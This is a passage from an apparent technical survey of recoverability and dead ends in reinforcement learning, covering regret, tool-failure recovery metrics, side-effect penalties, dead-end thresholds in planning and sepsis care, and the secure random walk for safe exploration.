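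Leike and colleagues need the condition for a theorem about regret, which is the difference between the total reward an agent could have expected under the best policy and what it can expect under its own. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step goes to zero. Their agent, which uses a method called Thompson sampling, is asymptotically optimal, which means that, in expectation, its value approaches the best value available *from its current position*. This does not guarantee that regret grows slowly enough. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to 0 forever. If it goes through the wrong door, every action it has left is optimal because all are equally bad, but its regret grows by 1 at every step.

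Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to the best value achievable from its own position, and recoverability brings that best value close to the best value achievable from the position of an agent that never erred. Under some mild conditions on discounting, the two together keep regret sublinear. Without recoverability, even the policy that is optimal for discounted rewards can have regret that grows linearly, because discounting can lead it into a trap that gives high rewards at first. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, since the agent has to explore all of them in case one contains a high reward.

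The definition takes the worst case over all policies and then a limit over time, so it gives a single result for the whole environment and doesn't score an agent's position at step 50. The result can also be odd. For example, an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does counts as recoverable, because the gap is always 0.

Whether an environment counts as recoverable also depends on how the agent discounts the future. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, a reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$ relative to a reward now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps hold 99% of the total weight, no matter how long the agent has been running. Suppose that after a mistake the agent gets no reward for ten steps, then goes back to earning 1 at every step. The agent loses $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the value, whenever the mistake happens.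 For this loss to shrink over time, agents would have to be able to recover faster and faster, and very few environments with repairable damage allow that. A row of slot machines meets the condition, but only because a bad pull has no effect on later pulls, so there is nothing to repair.

Leike and colleagues therefore point to a discount whose weight at step $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The agent's horizon, meaning the stretch of future that matters to it, then grows roughly with $\sqrt{t}$. The same ten-step detour reduces the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and about 0.5% at step 1,000,000, so the gap goes to zero. With this growing horizon, recoverability holds in every finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The horizon must still grow more slowly than $t$, or the agent might keep spending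 a fixed fraction of its time on exploration.

### Regret after a tool fails

A measure made for language-model agents applies the idea of regret to a recovery policy, meaning whatever an agent does when a tool call goes wrong. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, define Expected Recovery Regret (ERR) as

$$\text{ERR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{F}}\big[L(\pi,\mathcal{F}) - L(\pi^*,\mathcal{F})\big].$$

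Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the random process that produces faults such as delays and malformed responses, $\pi^*$ is the policy with the lowest loss, and $L$ is the discounted sum of losses over a run. A step's loss is 1 if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller penalty for the tokens it used.

Nobody knows $\pi^*$ for a real agent, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu predict the regret from an efficiency score:

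$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1 + \lambda C}, \qquad \text{ERR} \approx \frac{1 - \text{ES}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

RR is the share of runs that succeed, and $C$ is the cost of a run as a fraction of the highest cost observed. The paper sets $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the predicted regret is ten times the difference between the score and 1. The paper's own recovery method, FORTIFY, succeeded in 94.7% of runs and had a $C$ of about 0.33, which gives a score of 0.814 and a predicted regret of 1.86.

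Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested the prediction on four tool-use benchmarks with four open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, running each combination of benchmark, model and recovery policy 200 times. The observed regret for FORTIFY was 1.87. For a model with no recovery method, which succeeded in 38.2% of runs, the predicted regret was 6.88 and the observed regret was 7.17. The error was at most about 4% for all five policies compared. When they replaced the efficiency score with two other ways of combining success and cost, the errors rose to between 12% and 31%, so the close numerical fit depends on their particular formula. The ranking of the five policies doesn't, since it stayed the same with both alternatives.

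That fit warrants caution. Observed regret is measured against a reference policy, and Vuddanti and Chittiprolu use the best one they tested for each benchmark and model. The best policy tested should therefore have a regret of 0, but the lowest regret in the comparison is FORTIFY's 1.87. This is hard to reconcile with the definition unless the reference was a policy outside the comparison. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say that the shared reference might explain part of the agreement, and that they have not yet repeated the test with a much stronger or weaker reference.

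The predictor is also inaccurate on tasks that are hard for every policy. A perfect agent that starts in Damaged succeeds one time in twenty, so its efficiency score is at most 0.05 and its predicted regret is at least 9.5 out of 10. Its true regret is 0, because no policy does better. The prediction can be accurate only where the best policy succeeds efficiently and nearly always, which excludes most situations in which people ask whether an agent can recover.

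ERR describes a policy averaged over many runs, so it can help someone choose between two recovery methods. Even a perfect estimate of ERR would not show whether an agent now at step 30 can still recover, and Vuddanti and Chittiprolu deliberately make no predictions for individual runs.

### Losing access to other states

All of these measures concern one task or one stream of reward. Research on side effects concerns what else an agent may put out of reach while it does its task, such as an intact vase in its path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from $R(x;y)$, the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. Without discounting, this is $P^*(x)$ with $y$ as the goal. A simple penalty is $1 - R(s;b)$, where $s$ is the current state and $b$ is a baseline, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent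 had done nothing. But this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states $x$ in the set $S$: $$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$ In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it can be moved again. The simple penalty is at its maximum either way, and agents trained with it chose the corner. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer path. Computing the exact measure requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical outside such small worlds. The measure also gives every state equal weight,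 although people care about some far more than others.

### When the two kinds of measure disagree

Remaining chance and value lost can rank two states in opposite order. Suppose one agent's best chance of success has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, while that of another, with the poor backup mentioned earlier, has fallen from 0.06 to 0.05. The first agent has six times the second's chance of success, but it has also lost far more (0.60 against 0.01). If only one run can be continued, it should be the first, which is also the one to check when looking for a serious mistake.

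Which of two losses in value is larger can depend on whether they are measured as differences or as fractions of the starting value. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is a loss of 0.60, or two thirds of the starting value. A fall from 0.06 to 0.01 is a smaller difference, 0.05, but a larger fraction, five sixths.

If both runs begin in the same state, the raw drop cannot reverse the order, because each remaining chance is subtracted from the same number. The value lost by choice can still reverse it. For example, one agent might use the careful restore and end in Lost, while another uses the quick restore and ends in Damaged. Lost is the worse state, with a remaining chance of 0 compared with 0.05 for Damaged, but the first agent lost nothing by choice and the second lost 0.38.

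## What happens when a threshold on value decides which states are dead?

A ranking of states is enough to choose which of two runs to continue, but a planner deciding whether to continue at all, or a hospital system deciding whether to alert a doctor, needs a yes-or-no answer. A value threshold gives one by treating every state on the wrong side of a cut-off as dead. The cut-off can apply to expected cost, the estimated probability of a bad outcome, or the chance of returning to a safe state. Any of these cut-offs can mark a state as dead when success is still possible from it.

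### A price on failure

In planning, the simplest threshold comes from assigning a finite penalty to failure. Kolobov and colleagues begin with the obvious rule that an agent reaching a dead end incurs a penalty $D$ and the run stops. Because $D$ is finite, a planner can compare policies that risk reaching a dead end.

The rule has an odd consequence. Take a state with a single action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and to a dead end with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The expected cost from this state is

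$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon.$$

The penalty for a dead end is only $D$, so a state from which the agent may still succeed counts as worse in the model than one from which it cannot. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the action's cost is 10.01 and the expected penalty is 990. The total is 1,000.01, slightly more than the 1,000 for a dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues point out that a larger $D$ does not remove the paradox, since the state always costs $\varepsilon$ more than the penalty. This holds because they define the action's cost in terms of $D$. If the action has a fixed cost $c$, the state costs $c + (1-\varepsilon)D$, which exceeds $D$ only when $c > \varepsilon D$. With $c$ held at 10.01, raising $D$ to 2,000 brings the state's cost to 1,990.01, below the penalty. A large enough $D$ therefore removes the paradox for any one state with a fixed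 action cost, but for every $D$, another state could have an action cost high enough to bring it back.

On average the attempt saves the agent $\varepsilon D$ in penalties, so it isn't worth making when its cost $c$ exceeds $\varepsilon D$. The problem arises because the agent can't decline the attempt under the first rule.

Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up. Wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is $D$ or more, it pays $D$ and stops. If $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, the lowest expected cost from $s$ becomes

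$$J(s) = \min\Big\{D,\ \min_a \Big[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

No state can now cost more than a dead end, although a live state can cost the same. A planner can solve such a problem with standard algorithms after giving every state an extra action that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal. In the converted problem, every run that takes this action counts as reaching the goal, so anyone who wants the true chance of success has to calculate it in the original model.

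The same device works for agents that are still learning their environment. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a reset action with a fixed cost, which an agent can take when stuck in a dead end it did not know about. Without a reset, the cost of being stuck would be infinite and regret would have no sensible definition.

### Giving up on live states

In the database example, suppose the repair takes one hour and we measure the penalty $D$ in hours too. In Damaged, the expected loss is $1 + 0.95D$ if the agent tries the repair and $D$ if it gives up, so it should try only if $D$ is above 20. The agent therefore tries at $D = 100$, where the expected loss from trying is 96 hours, and gives up at $D = 10$, where it is 10.5 hours. The best chance of success is 0.05 in both cases.

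The threshold can classify a state as dead when success from it is certain. We can add a state called Paper, in which the backup is gone but the agent can retype everything from paper records. Retyping takes 200 hours and always works, so $P^*(\text{Paper}) = 1$. With $D = 100$, the agent gives up in Paper, and Paper has the same cost as Lost in the model.

One objection to the finite-penalty model is that it treats costly but live states the same as dead ends. The criterion of minimum cost given maximum probability avoids this problem. It also lets the agent give up, but only once the goal can no longer be reached, as *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes it.

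How much the objection matters depends on what the verdict is used for. If losing the data really is no worse than 100 hours of work, an agent that stops in Paper makes the right decision, just as someone may sensibly decide to miss a concert. But it would still be false to record the data as unrecoverable. A threshold on expected cost tests whether success is worth the work it takes, and success may not be worth that work even when it is certain.

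The size of $D$ also determines how much risk the planner accepts. Suppose a factory can follow either of two policies, with expected costs of $475 + 0.05D$ and $90 + 0.1D$. The first fails in 5% of runs and the second in 10%. Setting the two costs equal gives $385 = 0.05D$, so $D = 7{,}700$, where both policies cost 860. The riskier policy has the lower expected cost when $D = 7{,}000$ (790 against 825), and the safer policy does when $D = 8{,}000$ (875 against 890).

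The figure of 7,700 is the added cost of avoiding one failure. Excluding penalties, the safer policy costs 385 more per run and prevents one failure in every 20 runs, which gives $20 \times 385 = 7{,}700$. Someone who sets $D$ at 5,000 therefore accepts twice the failure rate of someone who sets it at 10,000, perhaps without knowing it.

At some values of the dead-end penalty $D$, actions with different chances of success can have the same expected cost. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues with $D = 4$, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may pick either, although the second succeeds twice as often.

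A large enough penalty removes this ambiguity because it leads to the same policies as an infinite one. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find such a penalty, but they report that a good value is usually easy to guess. On 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of $D = 500$ gave policies that were optimal under both the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster.

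A very large penalty could slow the search down. If waiting has a cost of 1 and leads back to the Waiting state, an estimate for that state that starts at 0 rises by 1 with each update and needs $D$ updates to reach a penalty of $D$. Yet when Kolobov and colleagues raised $D$ to 500 million, solution times changed by a factor of 1.5 at most, because their heuristics, including SixthSense, recognized most dead ends at once. With the heuristics switched off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude. The graded model's speed therefore depended largely on a binary test for dead ends.

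### A threshold for learned values

Planners need a model, and no complete model of a patient with sepsis exists, so Fatemi and colleagues estimate values from hospital records and compare them with thresholds. They call this method Dead-end Discovery. It uses two undiscounted value functions. The first, $Q_D^*$, described earlier, has a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 otherwise. The second, $Q_R^*$, has a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise, so it equals the highest achievable probability of recovery after an action.

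With its sign reversed, the first function gives the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after an action. Fatemi and colleagues show that this is the sum of three probabilities, $P_D$, $F_D$ and $M_D$. $P_D$ is the probability that the action leads to a dead end, and $F_D$ is the probability that it leads directly to the bad ending. $M_D$ covers the remaining failures, in which the next state is still live but the run ends badly despite the best later choices. For the quick restore, $P_D$ is 0.1, $F_D$ is 0 and $M_D$ is $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$, so $Q_D^* = -0.48$. The full set of values is:

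| State and action | $Q_D^*$ | $Q_R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start, careful restore | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Start, quick restore | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| Damaged, repair | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lost, anything | −1 | 0 |

According to the theorem, there is a single threshold $\delta_D$, strictly between −1 and 0, such that every action in every state has a value of at least $\delta_D$ unless it is certain to lead to a dead end or a bad ending. In the database example, the threshold must be above −1 and no higher than −0.95. A threshold of −0.9 would wrongly class the repair as certain to lead to a dead end or a bad ending.

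The threshold exists because a finite model has finitely many values, so there is a gap between −1 and the lowest value above it. A model with infinitely many states can lack this gap. If it contained damaged states whose repairs work with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their values would approach −1, and no threshold would separate all of them from the dead ends.

The theorem does not establish how wide the gap is, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be tiny. The path argument used earlier for dead ends gives a lower limit. If a model has $n$ states and no possible transition has a probability below $p$, an action that can still lead to success does so with a probability of at least $p^n$ under the best later choices. For ten states and $p = 0.05$, this limit is about one in ten trillion, far smaller than any error we could expect in a learned value.

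In practice, the threshold therefore has to be well above −1. In the Life-Gate navigation task, Fatemi and colleagues stopped training before the values had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for the first function and 0.7 for the second separated most dead ends from other states, with a few mistakes. Fatemi and colleagues suggest a threshold of −0.2 on the first function as an early warning.

The second function acts as a check on the first. If every run ends, $Q_R^* = 1 + Q_D^*$, as in the table, so the check would be redundant if the values were exact. But Fatemi and colleagues train a separate neural network for each function and require both values to cross their thresholds, so an error in one network is not enough to cause a false alarm. A low $Q_R^*$ by itself does not prove that a state is dead, because the theorem's threshold for this function separates actions that are certain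 to lead to a rescue state or a good ending from those that are not, and even the careful restore is not certain to do so.

### Red flags in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Each four-hour step includes 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A third network condensed each patient's history into a state.

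The networks trained on 75% of the patients, and the reported results cover a separate 20%, made up of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. "Death" here means the last entry in the record of a patient who died. That entry can come hours or days before biological death, for example when staff disconnect life support.

A treatment received a red flag if its estimated $Q_D$ was below −0.25 and its $Q_R$ below 0.75. Fatemi and colleagues chose these cut-offs to keep both false positives and false negatives low. Looser cut-offs of −0.15 and 0.85 gave a yellow flag. For a state, they used the median value over the 25 treatments, although a dead end is defined by the value of the best treatment. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates is often the one with the largest upward error, and the median is much less sensitive to such errors.

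The red flags became more common as death approached, and stayed rare among survivors:

| Hours before the record ends | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
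| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Even four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died were in a state without a red flag. Some of them may not have been in a dead end, because a patient can die when a better treatment would have saved them. The records cannot show which of them were beyond help. The yellow band caught more of the patients who died but also raised more false alarms. At 24 hours, it included a further 13.4% of those who died and 1.4% of survivors.

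Far more patients survived than died, so even a low false-positive rate produces some false alarms. If the rates at four hours hold for the whole test group, about 62 patients who died and 8 who survived were in red-flagged states. Because those 8 patients survived, their flagged states were not dead ends.

A lasting flag is better evidence of a dead end than a brief one, because a patient cannot leave a real dead end. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for about eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Most of the patients who died did not look hopeless on arrival, since 89.3% of them had no flag in their first eight hours.

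Fatemi and colleagues also examined what happened around each patient's first flag, red or yellow, in 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The two groups had similar estimated values before the flag, and their values diverged after it. Values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply, and the treatments given scored well below the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends. But doctors also treat patients more intensively when they see them getting worse, perhaps from signs outside the 44 variables. The records are not enough to separate these explanations, and Fatemi and colleagues leave this causal question for future study.

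Taken literally, a $Q_D$ of −0.25 means that the best later treatment would still save three patients in four. The flag is harder still to interpret because it uses the median value across treatments. At Start in the database example, the two actions have a median $Q_D$ of −0.29 and a median $Q_R$ of 0.71, so Start would get a red flag although the best agent succeeds from it nine times in ten. With 25 treatments, a state can get a red flag even when 12 of them have good values.

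Fatemi and colleagues warn that red flags "should not be interpreted as mathematical dead-ends with full precision" and that nobody should use them alone to deny a patient treatment. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a later version that estimates a distribution of outcomes. Its warnings came 10 hours earlier on average.

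### Treatments nobody tried

Calling a state a dead end is a claim about every possible treatment, but records contain only the treatments that doctors gave. Suppose a hundred agents landed in Damaged and all of them stopped without trying the repair. Every run would fail, and the logs would look the same whether the repair always works or never does.

A learning algorithm assumes a value for untried treatments, even if nobody chose that value. If every value starts at −1, untried treatments stay at −1. Fatemi and colleagues note that these treatments then all look like dead ends, which produces more false alarms. Neural networks often err in the other direction. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that a network may give an untried action an arbitrarily high value because no data contradict it, and this can hide a real dead end. The median reduces this problem for states,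 but Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably still extrapolate beyond the data.

One can instead avoid assigning values to actions missing from the data. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) argues that this is necessary and points to an existing method, batch-constrained Q-learning, that addresses the problem. This is safer, but it narrows the claim from "no treatment can save this patient" to "no treatment that doctors have given to similar patients can save this patient". The claim is narrower still because the 25 treatments differ only in their doses of fluid and vasopressors. They don't include an operation to remove the source of an infection, so the data cannot show that it would have failed.

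### Judging a state by the wrong policy

The values in Dead-end Discovery assume that the agent makes the best possible choices from the next step on. Some methods for safe exploration, where an agent must avoid accidents while it learns, have instead assumed that the agent follows its own policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why this makes the agent too cautious.

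Zhang and colleagues start from an earlier method called Recovery RL, which has a task policy that pursues rewards and a recovery policy that takes over when a learned estimate of accident risk reaches a threshold. Recovery RL calculates this risk as if the task policy would stay in control. An untrained task policy may crash from almost anywhere, so the method marks many safe states as unsafe, and the agent never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads a few times, decides they are dangerous and stops practising on them. In Otsubo's terms, the method identifies dead ends for one policy. The hasty agent in the database example would mark Damaged as dead because it never tries the repair.

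Zhang and colleagues instead base the estimate on the recovery policy, whose only objective is to avoid accidents. The best recovery policy has the lowest risk from every state, so at the same threshold an estimate based on it permits everything the old estimate permits, and usually more.

They also prove that a suitable threshold keeps the agent out of every dead end if the environment has no randomness and an accident always follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end. The risk estimate is discounted, so an accident on the next step counts as 1, an accident one step later counts as $\gamma$, and so on. Under the best recovery policy, a safe state therefore has a risk of 0, while a dead end has a risk of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, a dead end's risk is at least 0.387, which leaves a wide gap for the threshold.

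Randomness can eliminate the gap. Suppose the agent in one state has an accident on the next step with probability 0.5 and is otherwise safe forever. That state's risk is 0.5. A dead end that leads to an accident on the tenth step has a risk of only 0.387, so the live state has a higher risk than the dead one and no threshold can classify both correctly. Without discounting, the dead end would have a risk of 1 and the order would be correct. Zhang and colleagues use a small threshold in their experiments to allow for randomness and errors in the estimate.

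The experiments used five simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a target without entering unsafe areas. In PointGoal1, the new method earned an average reward of 14.1 and violated the safety rule in 3.5% of test runs. Recovery RL earned 1.2 with violations in 7.8%, and an agent with no safety mechanism earned 12.6 with violations in 75%. In CarGoal1, the new method earned far more than Recovery RL (15.4 against 1.8) but was less safe, with violations in 9.1% of runs against 4.3%.

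Zhang and colleagues also attached each safety mechanism to the same trained task policy. In PointGoal1, the recovery policy took over on 55% of steps with Recovery RL and 28% with the new method, while average reward rose from 5.5 to 10.6. The choice of policy does not explain the whole improvement, because Zhang and colleagues also changed how the estimate treats actions missing from the training data. A version of Recovery RL that planned over several steps but lacked this change was less cautious than the original, but it still intervened often and got little reward.

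### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put the threshold on the chance of returning home. Their agent explores an environment that it only partly knows, and at some random time $T$ someone recalls it. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P^{\pi_r}(S_T)\big] \ge \delta,$$

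where $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes and $P^{\pi_r}$ is its chance of getting home from there. The average covers the recall time, the luck of the run and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because in most environments some unlikely sequence of events would break the agent whatever it did.

Under this definition, safety is a property of a policy, and Moldovan and Abbeel use an example to show that a list of safe states cannot replace the definition. Two policies take the same first action and reach the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other then enters a state with no exit. The best chance of returning from the shared state is the same in both cases, and the policies differ only in the risks they take afterwards.

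The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and each shows a different way back. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that cannot tell which map is right may take the wrong route. Moldovan and Abbeel count such a trip as unsafe. The example of the twenty backup copies has the same problem.

Averaging the possible environments into one model can hide this kind of danger. Suppose a door either opens on every attempt or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt works half the time, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through with probability 1, even though its actual chance is 0.5.

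Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition guarantees that a policy is $\delta$-safe but rejects some $\delta$-safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map:

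| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

At a required level of 1.0, safe exploration was impossible. With no requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than the most cautious rover in the table. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the 0.98 requirement to an averaged model, the rover did as badly as with no requirement. The lowest level tested, 0.70, did best, and all the results come from one stretch of terrain. They therefore don't show how low the threshold could go before exploration suffers.

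Averaging over recall times can hide a disaster that is certain to happen unless a recall comes first. If the chance of a recall is 1% per step, a policy that explores safely for 400 steps and then drives into a pit is 0.98-safe, because the recall comes before the pit about 98% of the time. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the agent replans after every step, which prevents this once the pit is near. But each new plan may risk another 2%, and the condition doesn't add up the risks the agent has already taken.

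The later paper *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) again uses lists of states, but also requires a way back. The agent visits a state only if the state's predicted safety score passes a threshold and the agent can safely get there and return to states already known to be safe.

### What a cut-off guarantees

A threshold on exact values of $P^*$ limits the share of runs declared dead that would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor declares a run dead as soon as $P^*$ falls below 0.1. No policy succeeds from that state with a probability of 0.1 or more, so on average fewer than one in ten of these runs would have succeeded, whichever agent continued them. Someone who stops runs to save money can therefore set the maximum expected share of wrong verdicts in advance.

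The other thresholds do not give this guarantee. A cut-off on expected cost can classify Paper as dead, even though success is certain from there. A cut-off on the values of one policy limits errors only for that policy, and the median used for the sepsis patients can flag a state like Start, whose best chance of success is 0.9. If the values are estimated, any guarantee also depends on how accurate they are.

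Even with exact values, a run that a threshold classifies as dead can later count as alive. Suppose the repair in Damaged has two stages, and the first works one time in ten and the second one time in two. The best chance of success is 0.05 at first and 0.5 once the first stage has worked. With a cut-off of 0.1, the run is dead in Damaged, alive after the first stage, and dead again if the second stage fails. A run can cross a threshold many times, so counting these crossings as lost goals may count the same run more than once. This can't happen with the true set of dead ends, because a run can enter it only once.

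## What does the security condition require, and can it always be met?

A threshold classifies a state, but an agent that is still learning must also decide how often to try each action, including ones that may be fatal. Fatemi and colleagues (2019) proposed a limit on these choices called security. The more likely an action is to lead to a dead end, the less often the agent may choose it.

### The bridge effect

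Fatemi and colleagues proposed the security condition to address a problem with exploration. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts by trying actions more or less at random and learns from any rewards it finds. Learning this way can take an impractical number of training steps when the environment has many dead ends and the rewards are far from the start. They call this combination the bridge effect.

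*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two members of the team (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), formally defines the effect. It exists if, for every whole number $N$ above 1, an agent that picks every action with equal probability is less likely to reach a positive reward in $N$ steps than to enter a dead end.

The test case is a game in which the agent must cross a bridge. Any step off the bridge begins a fall of random length that always ends in failure. The agent keeps choosing actions as it falls, but it receives no signal that the fall has begun.

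Suppose half the moves at each point lead off the bridge. An agent moving at random stays on for ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts, and for 24 steps about once in 17 million. It reaches the far end of a 24-step bridge at most that often, so it will almost never receive the reward it is supposed to learn from.

### A cap on each action

As before, $P_D(s,a)$ and $F_D(s,a)$ are the probabilities that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to a dead end or directly to a bad ending. The policy chooses $a$ in $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$. In the 2021 form, which Fatemi and colleagues wrote for their work on sepsis, the condition is that for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

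$$\pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lambda \le P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a).$$

For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end or to death more than 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The strictest $\lambda$ that applies is $P_D + F_D$, so the condition caps the probability of choosing each action at $1 - P_D(s,a) - F_D(s,a)$.

The earlier form, as Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state it, counts only dead ends. Read literally, it puts no cap on an action that immediately ends the run in failure, so the term $F_D$ adds one. The earlier form also uses $\lambda$ for the permitted frequency rather than the risk, but this does not change the condition.

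An agent can't apply either form directly. To calculate $P_D$ it would have to know which states are dead and how likely each action is to lead to them, and it is exploring because it doesn't know this.

### A rule that an agent can learn

Fatemi and colleagues get around the difficulty with the value function $Q_D^*$, which with its sign reversed is the lowest achievable probability of failure after an action. To see how it relates to the condition, consider where the action can lead:

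- to a good ending, which adds nothing to the probability of failure
- to a bad ending, with probability $F_D$
- to a dead end, with probability $P_D$, after which failure is certain
- to a live state $s'$, from which even the best later play fails with probability $1 - P^*(s')$, if every run ends.

Adding these up gives

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{live } s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[1-P^*(s')\big]}_{M_D(s,a)}.$$

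The last term can't be negative, so

$$1 + Q_D^*(s,a) = 1 - P_D - F_D - M_D \;\le\; 1 - P_D - F_D.$$

Any policy that keeps $\pi(s,a)$ at or below $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$ therefore satisfies the security condition. When every run ends, $1 + Q_D^*$ equals $Q^*$, so the probability of choosing an action may be no higher than the best achievable chance of success after taking it.

The rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary, as the database example shows:

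| State and action | $P_D + F_D$ | $M_D$ | Cap from the condition | Cap from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, careful restore | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Start, quick restore | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Damaged, repair | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lost, anything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition gives the two restores the same cap because each leads to Lost one time in ten. It leaves out the danger in Damaged because Damaged is a live state. The rule includes that danger through $M_D$ and caps the quick restore at 0.52.

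### Learning the caps

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri describe how an agent can learn the caps as it explores. Every action starts with an estimated value of 0, which they call a "presumption of innocence", so every cap starts at 1. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just observed. If an action always fails immediately, each try multiplies its cap by $1-\alpha$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the cap drops below 0.1 after 22 tries. If the action begins a long fall, its cap starts to drop only after the low values have spread back from the end of the fall.

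The caps can be useful before the agent has learned everything. Suppose it has learned that Lost has a value of −1 but hasn't yet tried the repair, so its estimate for Damaged is still 0. The value of the quick restore then settles at −0.1 and its cap at 0.9, which is exactly what the condition requires. Once the agent learns how rarely the repair works, the cap falls to 0.52. But the cap is too loose until the agent has learned the value of Lost. If its estimate for Lost were −0.5, the cap would be 0.95.

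The simplest method based on these caps is the secure random walk, which the 2019 paper introduced. It chooses actions in proportion to their caps:

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1+q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\big[1+q(s,a')\big]},$$

where $q$ is the current estimate of $Q_D^*$. If every action in a state has a value of −1, the walk picks among them with equal probability. At Start, once the values are accurate, it chooses the careful restore 63% of the time and the quick one 37%.

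The agent makes these choices only to gather experience. It also learns a second set of values from the same steps, based on the actual task's rewards, and uses those values to pick the best action after training.

### Results on the bridge

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared the secure random walk with three conventional ways of exploring. One took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the action that looked best. Another, Boltzmann exploration, favoured actions with higher estimated values. The third used counts of what the agent had already tried. They report that conventional methods could need millions of episodes to reach a reasonable policy on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15. The secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in under 3,000 episodes.

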